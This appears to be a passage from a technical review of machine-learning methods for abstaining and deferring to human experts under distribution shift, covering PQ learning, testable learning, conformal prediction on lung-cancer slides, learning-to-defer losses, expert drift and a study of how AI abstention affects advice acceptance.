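The guarantee requires that one rule in the class labels both the old and the new data correctly. That rule is itself a candidate in step 2. If h made too many errors on the accepted new inputs, the search would find the true rule, or one that disagreed with h even more, and would continue. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, and so it seldom abstains on fresh inputs from P. With probability at least 1 − δ:

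Errors on Q ≤ 2ε, and abstentions on P ≤ ε, where ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the class of rules is by the largest number of inputs the rules can label in every possible way. For diameter cut-offs, d is 1. With δ = 0.001, the theorem limits errors to 19 percent with 10,000 examples from each source, and to 2.2 percent with a million from each. For a large neural network, d is so much larger that the formula gives no useful limit at any realistic sample size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the total of errors and abstentions must be at least proportional to √(d/n), so a better algorithm could improve the constants but not the general rate. Without shift, errors shrink faster, roughly in proportion to d/n.

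The error limit also applies to errors as a share of all new inputs, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers on a tenth of the inputs, an error rate of 2 percent means a selective risk of 20 percent. The theorem sets no fixed limit on abstention on Q, and could not, because abstaining on everything may be the right response to data entirely unlike the training set.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that one rule is correct. All the cut-off rules classify a 20 mm lesion as a melanoma, so the system answers even if no lesion in its training data was that large. If the new clinic sees many large, harmless birthmarks, those answers are wrong. Inputs from a new class also break the assumption, but broader labels can avoid the problem. For example, a classifier that sorts lung scans into normal and abnormal has a correct label for COVID-19. When the best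 available rule has an error rate of η on both data sets, no method can guarantee that the error rate on Q and the abstention rate on P are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5 percent when η is 1 percent.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version, which has no guarantee of its own, on handwritten letters. They trained one classifier on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and a second to tell old inputs from new. The system abstained on inputs that the second classifier identified as new. In one test, half the new images were capitals. In another, half were near-copies of eight images that the first classifier had got wrong. The simplified version reached low error rates on both tests while rarely abstaining on images like the old ones. SelectiveNet, which uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.81 percent in the test with capitals but failed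 on the copies. Any rule fixed before the new data arrive has this weakness, since an adversary can find one confident error and repeat it.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole data set

Step 2 of Rejectron can be very slow. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a subroutine that, given any data set, finds the rule that makes the fewest errors on it, and for many classes of rules nobody has a fast one. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, explain that the difficulty isn't specific to Rejectron, because PQ learning is equivalent to another learning problem that researchers believe takes more than polynomial time even for simple rules such as "A and B and C".

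Klivans and colleagues get faster algorithms by weakening the requirements on the learner. Their learner either rejects the whole new data set or accepts it and labels every input. If it accepts, its error rate on the new data is at most ε with high probability. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old, it must accept with high probability. One of their algorithms compares the averages of the input features, and of products of up to k features, between the two data sets. It rejects if any of these averages differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses its sign as the label.

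For rules that compare a weighted sum of d features with a cut-off, a refined version takes time d^O(log 1/ε) when the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The algorithms require such assumptions about the training inputs but none about the new inputs. The refined version still requires that one rule be correct on both data sets. Other versions allow for imperfect rules, with an error bound that grows with the errors of the best rule.

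A testable learner is less flexible than a PQ learner, which could abstain on the phone photographs and classify the rest. The testable learner may refuse to classify any patient, even when the shift is harmless, because it only has to accept data distributed exactly like the training data. It is therefore better suited to deciding whether to use a classifier at a new hospital than to handling individual cases there.

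### Knowing when to stop imitating

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to a system that copies an expert's actions over many steps, such as a self-driving car. The learner is given the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the situations in the new one. For driving, this could be dashcam footage that doesn't record the steering. The learner must rarely stop in the training environment, and until it stops in the new one, it must do nearly as well as the expert.

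Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would multiply the number of recorded trips needed by H², or 10,000 for 100 steps. Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by judging whole trips. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, checks it against a small set of others that also fit, and stops at the first disagreement. If K checking policies and the true expert policy were all random draws from the same distribution, the expert's would have at most a 1 in K + 1 chance of disagreeing with the followed policy before all the others did. Goel and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that a small set is enough, however long the trip. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, their formula gives at most 140 policies.

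They also analyze what happens if the expert takes over when the system stops, and limit the harm the system can do before then. The analysis assumes the expert takes control at that same step, which a distracted driver may fail to do. The method also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, so it cannot prepare a car for a place where nobody has driven yet. For policies that choose actions at random, they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

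### Refitting the threshold with new labels

Labels from the new setting make most of these assumptions unnecessary. If experts label a random sample of new cases, the operator can apply the binomial formula from the 2017 algorithm to that sample. This works even if the mix, the relation between input and label, or the list of classes has changed, because the count includes every kind of error.

With no errors among the accepted cases, a bound of b at failure probability δ takes ln(δ) / ln(1 − b) of them. At δ = 0.05:

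| Upper bound on selective risk | Accepted cases, one fixed threshold | Accepted cases, best of ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |

The last column divides δ by ten to cover ten thresholds that the operator listed in advance. A real classifier will make some errors. If about 1 percent of its answers are wrong, showing that the error rate is below 2 percent at one fixed threshold takes about 520 accepted cases. At 70 percent coverage, experts would need to label about 750 cases if they label the sample before the system sorts it. A hospital could manage that for a common disease but perhaps not for a rare one, and the bound holds only until the data change again.

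### A test on cancer slides

TRUECAM combines several of these repairs (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026). It sorts microscope slides of lung cancer into two subtypes, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Its network preserves distances between inputs, so it is less likely to place unfamiliar slides among familiar ones. TRUECAM also discards parts of a slide that don't help to tell the subtypes apart, and screens out slides that look unlike its training data.

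The system then uses conformal prediction, which returns the set of subtypes whose probability exceeds a cut-off. The method uses labelled cases to choose the cut-off so that the set includes the true subtype at a target rate, such as 95 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this rate "coverage", but it is different from the share of cases answered. The system answers when the set contains one subtype and abstains when it contains both.

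In a test on 89 patients from the same collection as the training data, a 95 percent target reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4, with about 15 abstentions. A stricter target leads to many more abstentions. With the distance-preserving network alone and a 99 percent target, the error rate among answers fell from about 12.5 to 1.9 percent, but only about 37 of the 89 patients got a correct single answer.

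Zhang and colleagues reset the cut-off for a second collection of patients using 100 labelled patients from that collection, then tested on the other 316. The sets again met their targets. An ordinary network's sets did too, which suggests that the new labels restored the guarantee. The specially designed network mainly reduced the number of abstentions.

Zhang and colleagues also added slides of normal lung tissue, for which both subtypes are wrong. With equal numbers of normal and cancerous slides and no screening, the sets contained the right answer 47.7 percent of the time, about half the 95 percent target, because half the slides had no right answer. Screening that caught 98 percent of the normal slides raised the figure to 93.1 percent, but it also turned away 13.1 percent of the cancer slides. Newer networks pretrained on large pathology collections separated normal from cancerous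 slides better. The researchers warn that a screening threshold chosen in testing may not work as well on unexpected inputs in use. They did not test the system in a clinic, where pathologists would have to diagnose the cases it withholds.

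## Deciding which cases a human should get

TRUECAM's rule for withholding slides depends only on the classifier, but the pathologist who receives those slides will read some kinds better than others. Madras and colleagues' formulation of learning to defer also counts the expert's loss on each case, so it differs from ordinary rejection when that loss varies.

Madras and colleagues tested deferral on criminal records and health records. Real experts' decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated the experts with other classifiers that had extra information. In one test on health records, they flipped the simulated expert's answers for male patients 30 percent of the time. A threshold on the classifier's output can't account for these errors, because the patient's sex can't be determined from the output, so the deferral decision has to depend on the input itself.

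### The deferral rule

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag worked out the theory in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the best rule is:

Defer when P(expert is right | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

To learn this rule, they treat deferral as an extra label. The network gets one more output, and the softmax makes the outputs for the labels and for deferral sum to 1. Each training example needs the correct label and the expert's answer. Its loss is:

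−log p(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · log p(defer)

If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and the example trains the classifier in the usual way. If the expert was right, the loss rewards both the correct label and deferral. Let e be the probability that the expert is right about x. The average loss is lowest when:

p(label) = P(label | x) / (1 + e), and p(defer) = e / (1 + e)

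Suppose a lesion has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three diagnoses, and the doctor is right about such lesions 80 percent of the time. The best outputs are 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the diagnoses and 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the largest output, so the system defers, as the rule requires.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent, meaning that minimising its average over all possible functions gives the best decision on every input. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Their experiment with linear models shows why the second assumption matters. On artificial data with two groups, one of which the expert classified well, the consistent loss did no better than comparing separate confidence scores for the classifier and the expert. A modified loss ignored the correct label wherever the expert was right, so the linear model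 could mainly fit the cases that the expert got wrong. This raised accuracy by 6.4 points.

Mozannar and Sontag also prove that the 2018 loss, extended to more than two classes, is not consistent. In their test on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the classifier trained with this loss learned never to defer. Its loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so training favoured predicting over deferring. They used their own implementation of the 2018 method, but the explanation points to a general problem. A network that has nearly memorised its training data makes few errors on that data, so it has few examples from which to learn when to defer.

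### People as experts

CIFAR-10H contains about 50 people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. Mozannar and Sontag drew the expert's answers at random from these, which gave an expert with 95.22 percent accuracy. They compared their method with separate confidence scores:

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy of the classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral as an extra label | 96.29% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
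| Separate confidence scores | 95.09% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The system with separate scores was slightly less accurate than the expert alone. The new method was about one point more accurate than the expert, but it sent the expert nearly half the images, while the system with separate scores sent a fifth.

Deferring to a fair expert can still make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They measured discrimination as the difference between the two groups in how often harmless tweets were flagged as hateful or offensive. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for the system that deferred by confidence scores. This can happen because the expert corrects only the tweets the system passes on, and these may come mostly from one group. Their own method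 did not significantly reduce discrimination either.

### What goes wrong on new inputs

The rule compares two probabilities, and a change in the data can make either one wrong. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study the same rule for a small model that can pass inputs to a larger one. They show that, when asking is free, each wrong decision costs the difference between the two accuracies. Here are some invented cases, in which the system relies on estimates from the old data:

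| Situation | Classifier's reported and true accuracy | Expert's assumed and true accuracy | Decision | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.80 | Answer | 0 |
| Classifier worse | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.80, 0.80 | Answer | 25 |
| Both worse | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.80, 0.60 | Answer | 5 |
| Both worse, expert more so | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.80, 0.50 | Answer | 0 |
| Only the expert worse | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.60 | Defer | 15 |

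If a fifth of all cases are like those in the second row, the system's overall accuracy is 5 points lower than it could be. In the fourth row, the system makes the right choice by luck but is still wrong 45 percent of the time. The classifier is never right on an input from a new class, so if it answers instead of deferring, accuracy on those inputs is zero rather than the expert's accuracy.

Training the rejector does not prevent these mistakes. The training loss is a sum over the training examples, so two rejectors that agree on those examples have the same loss, even if they differ on other inputs. If the skin clinic had no phone photographs in its training data, one rejector might defer on all of them and the other on none. The consistency theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only covers inputs that the training distribution can produce. Training the rejector on phone photographs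 would require the doctor's answers as well as correct labels, because the loss depends on both.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) compares two reweighted versions of the data, one giving more weight to inputs on which the classifier does well and the other to inputs on which the expert does well. The system defers where the ratio of the first to the second is low. The frequency of the input appears in both versions and cancels out, so the ideal rule does not favour deferring on an input just because it is unusual.

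### The few direct tests

Researchers have rarely tested learned deferral on changed inputs. Soen and colleagues corrupted their training data but tested on clean data, which is a different problem. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) ran the most direct test in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3 percent of which showed glaucoma, and added noise or blur to the test images. They compared two learned methods with five that defer when a measure of the classifier's uncertainty is high.

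One learned method was a network with deferral as an extra label. Lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made it defer less. The other method trained a small second network on the outputs of several classifiers, using Mozannar and Sontag's loss. On noisy images, the more this method deferred, the less accurate the classifier was on the remaining images, so the method was deferring images that the classifier would have got right. Even on ordinary images, it had learned to defer mostly on glaucoma cases, whether or not the classifier could recognise them.

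The best uncertainty method, SWAG, samples ten versions of the network's weights and measures how much their outputs differ. It still picked out likely errors under noise and blur. Other methods did worse, and one failed even on ordinary images. A small change in the threshold could make a system defer on everything.

These results favour uncertainty scores, but Wundram and Baumgartner tested only two learned methods on one collection of images. They also measured only the classifier's accuracy on the images it kept, not how well an expert would do on the rest. They tried photographs from a camera absent from the training data too, but no classifier was accurate enough on them for a meaningful test of deferral.

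Even without a shift, there is little evidence from real experts. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) report in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that studies in the field usually use simulated readers. They used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, pooled into a single reader. The classifier alone was 92.0 percent accurate and the radiologists 91.9 percent. Ordinary learned deferral only matched the classifier's 92.0 percent.

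Sun and colleagues then added the option of showing the radiologist the classifier's output, and accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. However, a rejector that received only the name of the finding, such as "fracture", did equally well. Because such a rule doesn't use the image, it would treat an unfamiliar X-ray the same as a familiar one.

### When the expert changes

The expert can also change, and a system that has learned one doctor's strengths may misjudge the next doctor's. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) say that all earlier systems needed retraining when the expert changed. Their system adapts to a new expert from a small sample of that person's decisions.

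The same person's accuracy can also vary during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore let the expert's probability of being right depend on time. One version of their system has a separate deferral output for each step in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and takes the expert's most recent known result as an input. The system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers.

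They compared both versions with a system that ignores time. The figures for images and tweets are percentages of correct answers. Those for X-rays are the probability that a case with the finding gets a higher score than a case without it:

| Test | Ignores time | One output per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, annotator 454 | 90.38 | 93.83 | 93.70 |
| CIFAR-10, annotator 1004 | 91.51 | 93.52 | 93.66 |
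| CIFAR-10, annotator 54 | 93.93 | 94.86 | 94.84 |
| Tweets, expert steadily declines | 90.70 | 91.62 | 92.05 |
| Tweets, expert warms up, then tires | 91.14 | 92.37 | 92.48 |
| Tweets, expert improves with practice | 93.03 | 93.43 | 93.90 |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

The simulated experts followed the accuracy of real annotators over time for CIFAR-10 and a study of fatigue for X-rays, with the changes enlarged to make differences between the methods clearer. When Mou and colleagues replayed each annotator's 200 actual answers, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the expert lowered performance by at most 0.36 points on CIFAR-10, although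 feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

The method assumes that the classification task does not change. If it does, adapting to the expert can lower accuracy. Suppose a doctor's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent over a work shift, while the classifier reports 85 percent confidence on new inputs that it gets right only 55 percent of the time. A system that ignores the doctor's fatigue still defers, because 85 is below 90, and is right 80 percent of the time. If the system accurately tracks the fatigue, it gives these cases to the classifier, and its accuracy on them drops to 55 percent.

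Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert's accuracy recovers. Occasional deferrals would reveal this. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) build such exploration into a system that learns as cases arrive. The available experts and their accuracy may change over time. After each case, the system is told only whether the label it gave, or the expert it asked, was right. It usually takes the action with the highest score, but with probability γ it picks at random among all the labels and available experts. Because it seldom tries some actions, it gives their results more weight to compensate.

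Dang and colleagues bound the regret, which is the system's total expected loss minus that of the best fixed rule of the same linear form. The bound grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over T cases, so the bound on average regret per case shrinks as T^(−1/3) and halves with eight times as many cases. The bound holds however the mix of inputs changes, provided that the probability of each label given the input stays fixed and linear scores can fit the problem well. In a test on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts, the system mostly chose experts who were right, even as their specialities and availability changed.

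Exploration would be hard to accept in a clinic. After the first few cases, the theorem sets the exploration rate γ to t^(−1/3), which is 0.1 at the thousandth case. With eight diagnoses and two doctors to choose from, about 8 percent of patients at that point would get a random diagnosis. A clinic could restrict the random choices to the doctors, but the system would then learn less about its own errors, and the proof would no longer apply.

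### The person who receives the cases

If an unfamiliar batch of cases reduces coverage from 95 to 70 percent, the expert's share rises from 5 to 30 percent, a sixfold increase. In a clinic that takes 1,000 photographs a day, a doctor who spends two minutes on each deferred photograph would go from 100 minutes of work to ten hours. The doctor is then likely to tire, and estimates of the doctor's accuracy from lighter days no longer apply. Capping the number of deferrals would protect the doctor, but the classifier would have to answer the remaining unfamiliar cases.

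Deferred cases also tend to be harder. Judging from the CIFAR-10H figures, the expert was right on about 93 percent of the images that Mozannar and Sontag's system deferred, compared with 95.2 percent of all images.

In many settings a person makes every decision and the AI only advises, so abstaining means giving no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects the way people treat the advice they do get. In a preregistered experiment, meaning one with hypotheses set in advance, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change the choice. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers had told this group that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, but they actually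 picked the two decisions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option:

| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the fall among less confident people was not significant on its own. People who rated themselves highly also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, and Wolczynski and colleagues offer this as the explanation. However, on two decisions where the first group got no advice, the other group was advised to switch to a different good option, even if their first choice had been just as good. That may have made confident people less willing to listen.

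All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it either improved decisions or did no harm. On unfamiliar inputs, some of the advice that remains after abstention will be wrong despite the classifier's high confidence. The experiment did not test whether people who had become more receptive to advice would still reject these errors.
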